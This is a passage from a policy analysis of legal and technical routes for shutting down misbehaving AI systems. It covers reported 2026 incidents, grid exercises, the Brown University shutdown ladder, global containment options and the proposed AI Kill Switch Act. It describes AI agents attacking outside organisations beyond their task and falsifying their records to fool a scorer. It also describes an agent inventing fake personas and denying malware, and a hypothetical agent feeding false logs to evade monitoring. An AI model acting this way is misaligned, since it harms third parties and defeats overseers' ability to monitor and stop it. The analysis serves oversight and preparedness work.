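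Hugging Face noticed sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which was probably two to four days after the first breach. The company recognised an AI attack from the pattern of activity but did not know which model was responsible or who was running it. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and say they did in hours what usually takes days.

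On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again about Hugging Face credentials its investigators had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that the attacker was its own models when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials because the attacker had used them.

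An official who knew the facts of 5 July could have justified an order to stop the tests, which would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But those facts were inside OpenAI. By 16 July Hugging Face had informed law enforcement, so officials could have known that AI agents had attacked a company, but not whose computers to disconnect. An order signed on 20 July would have been based on good evidence, but the attack had ended a week earlier.

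OpenAI had full control of its own computers but still needed time to be sure it had shut down every model. It reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, so the agents did not escape.

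In the worst case, the agent apparently mistook a public software project for part of the challenge. It submitted malicious code and invented people to vouch for it. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI published its report on 4 August.

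| Delay | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| First attack on an outsider to detection by the organisation running the test | About 10 days | About 3 days |
| Detection to attribution | About a day | Minutes |
| Detection to containment | 5½ hours to begin stopping the tests, 10 days to stop the last version | Under an hour |
| Detection to public disclosure | 2 days | 7 days |

The table counts OpenAI's detection from the alert of 19 July, because the alert of 27 June came before the break-ins in July.

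Detection was the longest delay before containment at AISI. The institute says it relied on general security monitoring, which was not built to watch the test as it ran. A member of the public noticed part of the problem before AISI stopped the agent. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which that person warns that the code contains malware. The agent denied it, then used a second fake account to agree with itself. An official reading that exchange would have seen an argument about a suspicious contribution, with what looked like two people defending it, which is hardly grounds for an emergency order.

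Before the alert, no official knew enough to apply to a minister or a judge for an order. After the alert, AISI did not need an order because it was running the agents and could stop them itself. Applying for one would only have used up the hour.

Detection can take much longer when nobody is looking. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of old tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which that search missed and the company found in August. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. AISI has also been searching its own archive, and had scanned about 40,000 records when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

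All of these incidents happened in tests with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often deployed models misbehave. OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had the agents' full records and staff who knew how to read them. A utility whose maintenance agent came from a supplier would probably have neither, so it could easily take longer to detect and attribute a failure.

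### What a delay costs when a failure spreads

An illustrative calculation shows why the same delay can be tolerable in one emergency and disastrous in another. If the number of affected systems doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *T* hours multiplies it by

2^(*T*/*d*)

A 24-hour delay means 16 times as many affected systems if the number doubles every six hours, and about 17 million times as many if it doubles every hour, provided there are that many systems to reach. In June, nine hours passed between the government's call to Anthropic and the loss of public access. A delay that long would multiply the number by about three at the slower rate and by 512 at the faster rate. Saving one hour of legal work would cut the final number by 11% at the slower rate and by half at the faster rate.

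Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of targets. The Slammer worm, a tiny program that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, began to spread on 25 January 2003. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak from network measurements and found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in all. It disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre in Washington state.

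Slammer spread too fast for any human decision to contain it. Even a shutdown as fast as Egypt's, which took 13 minutes, would have been too slow. Installing the patch Microsoft had released six months earlier, or having filters already in place, would have worked.

An AI failure like the one in July would spread more slowly than Slammer did. Slammer was 376 bytes long and could copy itself in a single message, while a large AI model needs a great deal of storage and specialised chips. The attack on Hugging Face grew because OpenAI's test system kept launching new agents and some of them found the message board. The agents did not copy themselves. METR counted more than 50 agents on the board within a few hours of the first message and about 700 in the attack by the afternoon of 11 July, which works out at roughly one doubling every 18 hours. This figure is crude because it depends on how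 many agents OpenAI happened to launch.

The number of agents may be the wrong thing to measure, since an agent that steals a password can reach new systems from where it is already running. At Hugging Face, agents went from running commands on one server to administrator control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, over a weekend. An official who heard about the first command immediately would have had time to issue an order by matching the fastest orders in the record, but one who heard on Monday would not.

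### What an official would need to know

Four facts would support an order to cut off an AI system, and the summer's incidents suggest how hard each is to establish:

- An AI system is causing the harm. Volume and speed are good clues. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a total of 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. But human hackers also use automated tools, and in AISI's case the agent passed itself off as several people.
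- Officials know where the system runs. Hugging Face did not know this when it went public. The agents had worked through other companies' services and strangers' leaked credentials, so the traffic pointed to many places.
- The failure is spreading, or soon will. Someone has to count affected systems at least twice, and can count only the ones that somebody is monitoring.
- The cut-off would help. It will not if the agent has already finished, if another copy is running elsewhere, or if it has left behind something that others can use. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused, so stopping the first agent alone would not have been enough.

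The best evidence for most of these failures is a record of what the agent did, and an agent may be able to alter it. The agents at OpenAI wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their records to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the records. They worked out how to make a record show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such falsification in parts of roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. All of it was small, and the investigators could still establish the main events. Falsification would matter more in an emergency, when an official might have only one record and no time to check it.

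An agent's stated reasons are not much more reliable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the AISI incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. An engineer who skimmed the reasoning during an emergency might conclude that the agent was only doing an exercise.

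Other records may be incomplete, or too large to read in time. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent records. They had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. They published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. Fortune (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and without that date other companies could not easily search their own logs for the same agents.

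Records that the agent cannot reach are better evidence than its own. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by comparing their separate findings. The credentials matched, and the name of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. In the utility's case, the switching schedules are weak evidence because the agent writes them. An official could get much better evidence within minutes from the neighbouring utility's measurements of power flow and a telephone call to the crew at a substation.

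### Two false alarms

Officials in a hurry have misread evidence about essential services before. In November 2011 a pump failed at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A technician found a connection from Russia, made five months earlier, in the control system's logs. On 10 November the state's terrorism and intelligence centre reported that hackers had stolen login details and destroyed the pump. When the report leaked a week later, newspapers treated the failure as perhaps the first foreign cyber attack to damage American infrastructure.

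The connection had come from Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. He had logged in while on a family holiday in Russia because the district asked him to look at some data. His username was in the log beside the Russian address, but nobody called him before the report went out. On 22 November federal investigators announced that they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

The second false alarm spread in less than a day. On 29 December 2016 the federal government published a list of internet addresses and other signs associated with Russian hackers. Burlington Electric, a city utility in Vermont, checked its computers and found that one laptop had contacted an address on the list. The next evening the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid, and Vermont's governor condemned Vladimir Putin. But the laptop was not connected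 to the grid's control systems, and the suspicious traffic seems to have come from an employee checking Yahoo email. The Post corrected its story, and by 2 January it was reporting that Russia did not appear to have targeted the utility.

Neither mistake led anyone to cut off a service, so the direct harm was small and consisted of wasted investigation, public alarm and accusations against a foreign government. The harm could have been much greater if officials had been able to disconnect services quickly on a low standard of proof. A Russian address in the logs of a broken pump would probably have satisfied a "reasonable suspicion" test on 10 November, and the mistake took 12 days to clear up. Shutting down the water district for those 12 days would have done far more damage than the broken pump did.

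Burlington Electric itself handled the alert well, given what it knew. It isolated the laptop and told the federal government. The alert proved false, but these steps had caused almost no disruption.

### How much proof to require

The laptop and the water district suggest that the proof an official needs should depend on what the official wants to disconnect. Suppose a cut-off costs *C* whether or not the failure is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. If *p* is the probability that the failure is real, acting makes sense when

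*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

In an invented example, isolating the utility's control computers overnight costs $1 million in extra staff and slower work, while blacking out its customers costs $50 million. Either step would prevent $500 million of damage from a real failure. Isolation is then worth doing if the chance that the failure is real is above 0.2%, and a blackout only if it is above 10%.

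Even when a detector is very accurate, the chance that an alarm signals a real AI failure may be below 10%. Suppose that one suspicious event in 1,000 is a real failure, and that the detector catches 99% of real failures but also flags 1% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so each alarm has only a 9% chance of being real. That chance is easily high enough to justify isolating the control computers, but not to justify a blackout.

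Waiting for better evidence may raise *p*, but it lowers *L* because some of the damage happens during the wait. In three more hours of investigation, a failure that doubles every six hours grows by about 40%, and one that doubles every hour grows eightfold. The official deciding whether to wait will rarely know how fast the failure is growing.

Avoiding false alarms is not the only reason to set a high threshold of proof for disconnection. Courts have more difficulty identifying a politically motivated order when the law requires less proof. Operators who have obeyed one mistaken order will also ask more questions about the next. And if a few signs of a runaway AI were enough to justify disconnecting a utility, a hacker could fake those signs to get the government to shut it down.

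A high threshold can also fail, as the events of 27 June at OpenAI illustrate. Staff had an alert, a correct explanation of it and the means to stop the test, but they waited for something worse. They would have lost a little research time by stopping it. A rule that required proof of serious harm would have allowed the same mistake. It would also favour an agent that tampers with its records, because missing evidence would count as a reason to leave it running.

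Setting one threshold for every kind of cut-off, as a law with a single definition of a triggering incident would, therefore seems a mistake. The dispute over the June order against Anthropic might have been milder if officials had asked for less on the evidence they had, such as a pause of a day or two while both sides tested the jailbreak. A short, narrow measure that lapses unless renewed needs less proof than an open-ended one, because a mistake does less harm and the pause gives people time to find out whether the failure is real.

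The changes the agent made after losing its credentials are ample reason to isolate the utility's control computers and suspend the agent's account. But they do not show that the failure has spread beyond that utility, so an official would need evidence from neighbouring utilities before disconnecting the region's utilities from each other.

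## Exercises and scenario studies of a cut-off

No government is publicly known to have disconnected an essential service because of an AI failure, so exercises and scenario studies are the nearest substitute for a real case. Electricity companies have rehearsed attacks on the grid, people playing cabinet members have argued over a scripted AI crisis, and researchers have examined what would stop officials from cutting power to a data centre. The people who write a scenario choose how early anyone notices the problem. This is a serious weakness because people took days to notice the real incidents of July 2026.

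### GridEx

Every two years, NERC's information-sharing centre runs GridEx, North America's largest exercise in defending the grid against cyber and physical attack. In the latest round, GridEx VIII, organisations practised their own emergency plans simultaneously on 18 and 19 November 2025, and executives held a tabletop discussion on 20 November. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). The association also reports that NERC released its lessons report on 2 March 2026 and plans the next round for 2027.

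Three of NERC's recommendations, reprinted in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, are relevant to how well a grid security emergency order would work. The first, which affects drafting, is that American and Canadian defence installations should work out with the industry what electricity supply they depend on. The Secretary of Energy can use section 215A to protect designated defence sites, but lawyers who don't know which lines feed a base can't safely write an order to disconnect anything near it.

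NERC also recommends better communication during a large emergency between reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, the body through which utility chief executives deal with the federal government. An order from Washington could easily reach a utility's chief executive through the council before the region's reliability coordinator heard of it. The control room would then have instructions from two authorities and would have to call both.

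NERC also asked the federal governments to help the industry identify technology it can legally use against drones. A utility that doesn't know whether it may use a countermeasure it owns has much the same problem as one that receives a cut-off order that may not be legal.

None of these recommendations includes a time. No grid security emergency order is on record, so the most useful measurement a future GridEx could make is the time from a simulated presidential determination to the last control room's confirmation that it has acted.

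Even that figure would need adjusting for an AI failure. The 2025 scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). Because hostile people caused the trouble, participants had little reason to ask whether a "malicious act" needs a malicious person. That question could delay the President's lawyers in the utility's case. Participants also knew the dates in advance. Like the 2026 heat waves, an exercise on a known date probably makes everyone look faster than they would be on an ordinary evening.

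Exercises are much better at finding missing procedures. A rehearsal in the autumn of 2025 would very likely have revealed that PJM had no written procedure for carrying out its January order on backup generators.

### Orders drafted in advance

In 2018, Stockton proposed drafting emergency orders in advance for use when an attack is imminent, while it is under way, and while companies restore power. His proposal included a matrix of sample orders and a framework for deciding when the President should declare an emergency. The Simons Center's *Cyber weapons and power grid security subject of report* notes that he also examined how such orders could supplement existing measures.

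It is not publicly known whether the department and the companies went on to write these orders. The Department of Energy's rule, *Grid Security Emergency Orders* (2018), describes the aim of an order as dealing with threats "as quickly and efficiently as possible", but it sets out steps without standard wording. The department would have good reason to keep any templates secret, since an attacker could use them to learn how the grid would respond, so the lack of published templates is weak evidence of whether they exist.

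The 2026 orders for PJM unintentionally tested the idea of template orders, under a different section of the law. The orders reused wording, but the department signed the first one on the day PJM asked for it, with only a similar Texas order as a model, so the reuse was probably not the main reason they were fast. PJM took longer to prepare to carry out the order. This suggests that the engineering studies Stockton asked for would save more time than the templates.

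A template for an AI failure would also need different contents from one for a cyber attack. For the utility in the example, it might direct the company to close its control network to outside traffic, freeze all switching schedules and confirm each change by telephone, with blanks for the company's name and the start time. Someone could fill it in without knowing what was wrong with the agent.

Stockton's more recent *Weathering the Storm* (2026) discusses "strategic power islanding", the deliberate separation of part of the grid so that it can run alone while a blackout spreads elsewhere. Such planning would help officials isolate a utility by opening its power lines. A utility that imports much of its electricity can run alone only if it disconnects some of its own customers, and it must choose them beforehand.

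### Rehearsing an AI crisis

RAND's mock meetings of the National Security Council's Principals Committee are more relevant to a cut-off. In Robot Insurgency, a scenario on which RAND has published findings, cyber attacks disrupt infrastructure around Los Angeles, and players have to consider that AI agents may be responsible. The measures players wanted depended heavily on whether they blamed a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI that nobody controlled.

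A real incident supports that finding. When Hugging Face announced the attack on its servers, officials could not have known who was responsible. An exercise can resolve that question in an afternoon because someone in the room already knows the answer, whereas real investigators might not have one for days. Exercises are therefore better evidence of what officials would argue about than of how long they would argue.

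In their 2025 study of preparedness for loss of control, Somani and colleagues at RAND recommended that AI developers establish clear protocols for escalating a warning and rehearse them regularly. OpenAI's experience supports this, because a drill on who must be told and who may stop a test would have addressed the gaps that let its tests continue after the first alert. AISI's quick response to its alert was closer to what the RAND researchers recommend.

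The researchers also want governments to consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and better tracking of computing resources. Each of these would help officials learn sooner that they have a decision to make. This matters because the researchers warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. They consider ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection essential, but say these may not be enough.

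The researchers also point out that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and that people can run and modify open-source models with little monitoring. An exercise based on the known behavior of one company's model could therefore leave officials unprepared for a modified copy of it.

### The Brown University study

The most direct study of a power cut-off is *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October. Jeff Colgan, a political scientist who directs the lab, led the work with contributors from Brown, the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Oxford. They asked what would happen if the United States concluded tomorrow that an AI had escaped its deployer's control and that someone had to cut its electricity. They found that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do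 so within the law".

The researchers studied only US legal authority over sites where advanced models are in use. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than training sites. They used RAND's definition of loss of control and excluded human misuse and ordinary breakdowns because, in their view, both involve an owner whom officials can order to act.

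#### Six rungs

They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with the least precise and most costly at the end.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deploying company | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | The AI holds accounts that nobody knows about |
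| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel network disconnection | Carriers, internet exchanges and data-centre landlords | Officials miss a path, or their legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI has computers abroad |

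The maintenance agent kept changing schedules after engineers revoked its credentials, so half of rung 2 has already failed. The utility could still disconnect its networks. If the agent runs in the cloud, the next calls would be to the developer and the cloud company, and cutting the electricity supply would be a much later step.

Trying milder measures first is a sensible way to limit damage, but it is slow if officials wait for each measure to fail before they try the next. PJM's milder measures alone took six hours on 2 July 2026. Officials could save much of that time by preparing the later measures while colleagues try the earlier ones. For example, a lawyer can draft an application to a judge while the cloud company looks for the right account.

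Colgan and colleagues expect officials to reach the last step in one of four situations: the developer refuses to act for commercial or legal reasons, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people fail to agree in time that they have lost control. An AI resisting shutdown could help cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so the researchers warn against treating such a combination as unlikely bad luck. That reasoning is sound for a capable AI trying to survive, but in the more ordinary failures that make up most of the record, the four are closer to independent and would rarely occur together.

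#### An agent on leased computers

In the researchers' hypothetical case, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The developer cannot shut down the adapted agent, because the licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the computers it runs on.

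Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of its access. It then starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. Meanwhile it gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring looks normal.

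This case is harder than the June 2026 order against Anthropic, where the developer and a few cloud companies controlled every copy of the models. The falsified logs also go further than the small falsifications METR found in OpenAI's tests. But the basic timing is realistic. The agent works unnoticed for weeks, as the intruders did in Ireland's health service, so even a court order that takes a full day after detection adds little to the total time.

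The law may help slightly more here than the researchers' general conclusion suggests. Unauthorised access and disguised payments look like a crime by the firm's own staff, so investigators could reasonably suspect a crime before they knew that an AI was responsible. A magistrate could then approve a warrant to seize machines in a single data centre. If the agent had got into utilities' control systems, the President might also have grounds to find an imminent danger to the grid. Acting on those grounds would still depend on the unsettled meaning of "malicious act", and on showing that cutting off the data centre would protect the grid.

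A warrant would be a way to shut down the machines rather than cut their electricity. The researchers think going to court is the realistic option if private companies will not act voluntarily, and they call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". They identify five ways an order could fail, including trouble locating the AI, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. They concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself on other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

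### Data centres running on backup power

The researchers' point about backup power is the easiest of these to check against events. They refer to two recent cases in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost grid connection. Two disturbances in Northern Virginia fit that description.

On 10 July 2024 a fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage dips in under 90 seconds. NERC's review of the incident found that about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid at almost the same moment. This happened without a grid operator disconnecting it, because the data centres' own protective equipment counted the dips and switched the sites to backup power. In many cases staff later had to reconnect the sites by hand.

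The 3.8-gigawatt loss of 22 July 2026 was a larger event of the same kind. Early accounts gave lower figures. TechNews' *全球最大資料中心聚落出狀況！3 GW 用電瞬間消失，美國電網一度失衡* (2026), citing Reuters, reported a loss of more than 3 gigawatts, or about 3% of demand on PJM's grid at the time. A transmission line had failed, and many data centres switched to backup power at the same time. Voltage and frequency fluctuated from Washington to Chicago, and the grid returned to normal after about ten minutes.

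These events support the researchers' claim, with two reservations. In both events, the sites left a working grid and could return to it, so neither tested how long a data centre can run after officials disconnect it and keep it disconnected. A fall in grid demand is also good evidence that sites changed their power source, but it doesn't show that every server kept working. Batteries typically power a large site for only a few minutes, until its diesel generators start. After that, how long the site can run depends on the fuel in its tanks and whether anyone delivers more.

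An official who wanted to stop the computers would therefore also need the operator to shut down its generators, or would have to stop fuel deliveries and wait. An operator willing to turn off its generators would presumably be willing to turn off the computers, making it unnecessary to cut the power. Cutting grid power is most useful against a site with no working generators, or as pressure on an operator who will eventually run out of diesel.

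PJM's emergency procedure gives customers 15 minutes to move to their generators. In 2026, data centres shed 3 gigawatts "in seconds" (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). The equipment at many sites can evidently switch in a tiny part of those 15 minutes, so people would spend the rest passing messages and making decisions.

Howland reported that PJM was considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances such as voltage dips. The sites would keep their generators, however, so they could still run after officials cut off the supply.

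### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

The ladder depends on officials being able to identify the computers involved. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers the opposite case, in which an AI has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world and presents an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three possible measures with global reach that the United States might take quickly and alone, and excludes local ones such as cutting power to data centres.

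The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. A strong pulse covers about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, but the pulses would badly damage the power grids that people need. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for an attack and respond in kind. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

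A global internet shutdown is less destructive and not much more practical. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- The largest network companies could withdraw their routes, as Egypt's providers did in 2011. If all of them did so at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might detect the change and reverse it.
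- The operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Only 12 organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Crews could physically disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

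A fast order would be of little use with the root-server option. Even if all 12 operators obeyed within minutes, the effect would come about 18 hours after the six-hour limit in the utility's case. Vermeer assumes in his plans that the US government could gain control of the organisations concerned, including foreign ones, but he does not examine which law would allow this. Section 706 would not allow it, at least outside the United States.

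All three methods would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the computers it occupied and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to release simpler AI tools, either to find and delete the rogue AI or to use up the computing power it needs. He regards these tools as speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread this far, so prevention matters most. Where officials can identify specific targets, he suggests, they might cut power only to a cluster of data centres or a region. Colgan and colleagues found that officials could not lawfully do this quickly and that the data centres might keep running even if they did.

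### Would officials act first and settle the law later?

Many people's first reaction to the Brown study will be that nobody would consult a statute while an AI was taking over hospitals. They will expect officials to order the cut-off, companies to obey, and judges to review it months later.

Past orders give this considerable support. Ben Sliney grounded US air traffic without a precedent, and the orders on Anthropic's models and the Michigan coal plant both had their effect before any court could rule on them. Companies that obey a legally doubtful section 202(c) order also have legal protection, so a utility takes little legal risk by complying.

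Colgan and colleagues accept part of the objection, writing that people might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Their argument rests on what they call a middle-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on computers that officials can identify. Hundreds of organisations are losing money and some hospitals are at risk, but society is not about to collapse. In that situation, a utility's lawyers will ask which law requires the company to cut off a paying customer, and a governor will have to consider what a judge will think next month.

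The reply is persuasive about companies but less so about governments. The June order addressed a moderate danger at most, since nobody had shown that the jailbreak had harmed anyone, yet officials used a doubtful power. But Anthropic withdrew the models only after a binding letter, so officials needed some legal basis, even if a weak one was enough. It is much harder to find a federal power that would support even a weak letter for a private hospital or a commercial data centre.

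The objection is strongest in an extreme emergency, but even then, ignoring the law would remove only one of the delays. In the earlier example, the utility's cut-off would still come 20 minutes late without the hour of legal work. Officials would also still have to find the right computers and deal with their generators.

Relying on people to break the rules also makes it harder to prepare. The Department of Energy can't openly draft an order it knows to be unlawful, send it to utilities for engineering studies or rehearse it at the next GridEx. Companies would first see the order during the emergency, and the staff on duty would have to decide whether to believe it. A utility engineer who gets an unexpected call at nine in the evening from an official the company has never dealt with will probably want to verify it by calling back on a number from the company's own list.

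## Proposed shutdown laws and automatic triggers

Officials who wanted to stop the maintenance agent tonight would have to use a law written for wars, storms or exports. Legislators in Washington and London, and the governor of California, have proposed powers meant for AI. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. It would probably let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the supplier to cut off the agent, but it would not let anyone isolate the utility. Another way to save time is to choose in advance a measurement that triggers an automatic shutdown, as stock exchanges do to halt trading. That could work for a single agent, but nobody has a measurement good enough to trigger the disconnection of a whole sector.

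### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The draft text dated 13 July (*AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) would give new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The department would have another 90 days to publish voluntary standards for doing so.

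A company is covered if it meets two conditions. The computing power used to develop the AI system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The mid-sized firm in the Brown University researchers' hypothetical case, which ran an adapted model on leased computers, would probably fall below the revenue threshold.

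The revenue test may also leave out the newest models. Read literally, the test counts revenue from the particular technology, and Claude Fable 5 had earned nothing in the calendar year before its release. Officials could argue that "technology" means a company's whole line of models. The Secretary could settle the point by rule, since the bill requires the department to update its definitions every year.

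The Secretary could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of "covered incident":

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
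- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last of these requires far less evidence than RAND's definition of loss of control, because nobody has to show that the consequences could be catastrophic. One of the bill's examples is a system that disobeys its operator "in a context relating to critical infrastructure". That describes the maintenance agent well, but it might also describe a utility's chatbot that ignored an instruction and did no harm. Much would therefore depend on the Secretary's judgement.

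Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof and requires no prior hearing, so the Secretary might need to make only a few telephone calls before acting. The order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could range from suspending one account to shutting a model down for everyone.

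The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would have to verify that confirmation by audit, inspection or other forensic means. Few existing powers require such a check. OpenAI's first attempt to shut down its research models in July missed one, which suggests the check is worthwhile.

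The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore wait a week without getting relief. It would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The court could probably suspend the order sooner, because the bill provides only that petitioning the Secretary does not suspend it.

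Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. At that maximum, a company that barely met the revenue test could lose a year's revenue from the model in 25 days. Other violations, such as failing to report an incident within 15 days, could cost up to $2 million a day.

The bill would not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a late report but far too long for a shutdown switch that fails during an emergency, although the Attorney General could separately ask a court to intervene.

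An order would also have no expiry date, unlike the 15-day orders under section 215A of the Federal Power Act. Unlike Australia's law, the bill does not protect a company from customers' claims when it obeys an order, so a cautious supplier might consult its lawyers before switching off a hospital's account.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post in the House, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before the year's session ended. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, though he could reintroduce it.

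### An incident that "has occurred"

Under Lieu and Moran's proposal, the Secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred", which at first sight would make officials wait until damage had been done. By contrast, the President can act on imminent danger under section 215A, and ministers in Australia and Britain can act when an emergency is about to happen.

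The wording matters less in practice than it seems, because some of the covered incidents are early signs of trouble. An agent that hides its actions from a monitor has caused an incident even if it has damaged nothing. In the utility's case, an incident would probably have occurred when the agent made its first unrequested change, or at the latest when it carried on after engineers revoked its credentials. Officials could therefore act before the bad schedules reached a neighbour.

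The wording would matter more when a model is dangerous but has not yet caused an incident. The June order against Anthropic rested on a jailbreak that researchers had demonstrated. If nobody had used it outside a test, there was no covered incident, and the Secretary could not have acted under Lieu's bill. Lieu criticises the order as a "blunt trade instrument" in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), but his bill would not clearly have given officials a better one. Under the bill, the department would consider rules for a "credible risk" of an incident. Those rules would govern what companies must be able to do, but would not allow the Secretary to order them to use those capabilities before an incident.

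### The exclusion for tests

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system or provoking it to misbehave to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense because testers produce deception and disobedience on purpose, and companies would have a reason to test less if each case could lead to a report and a shutdown order.

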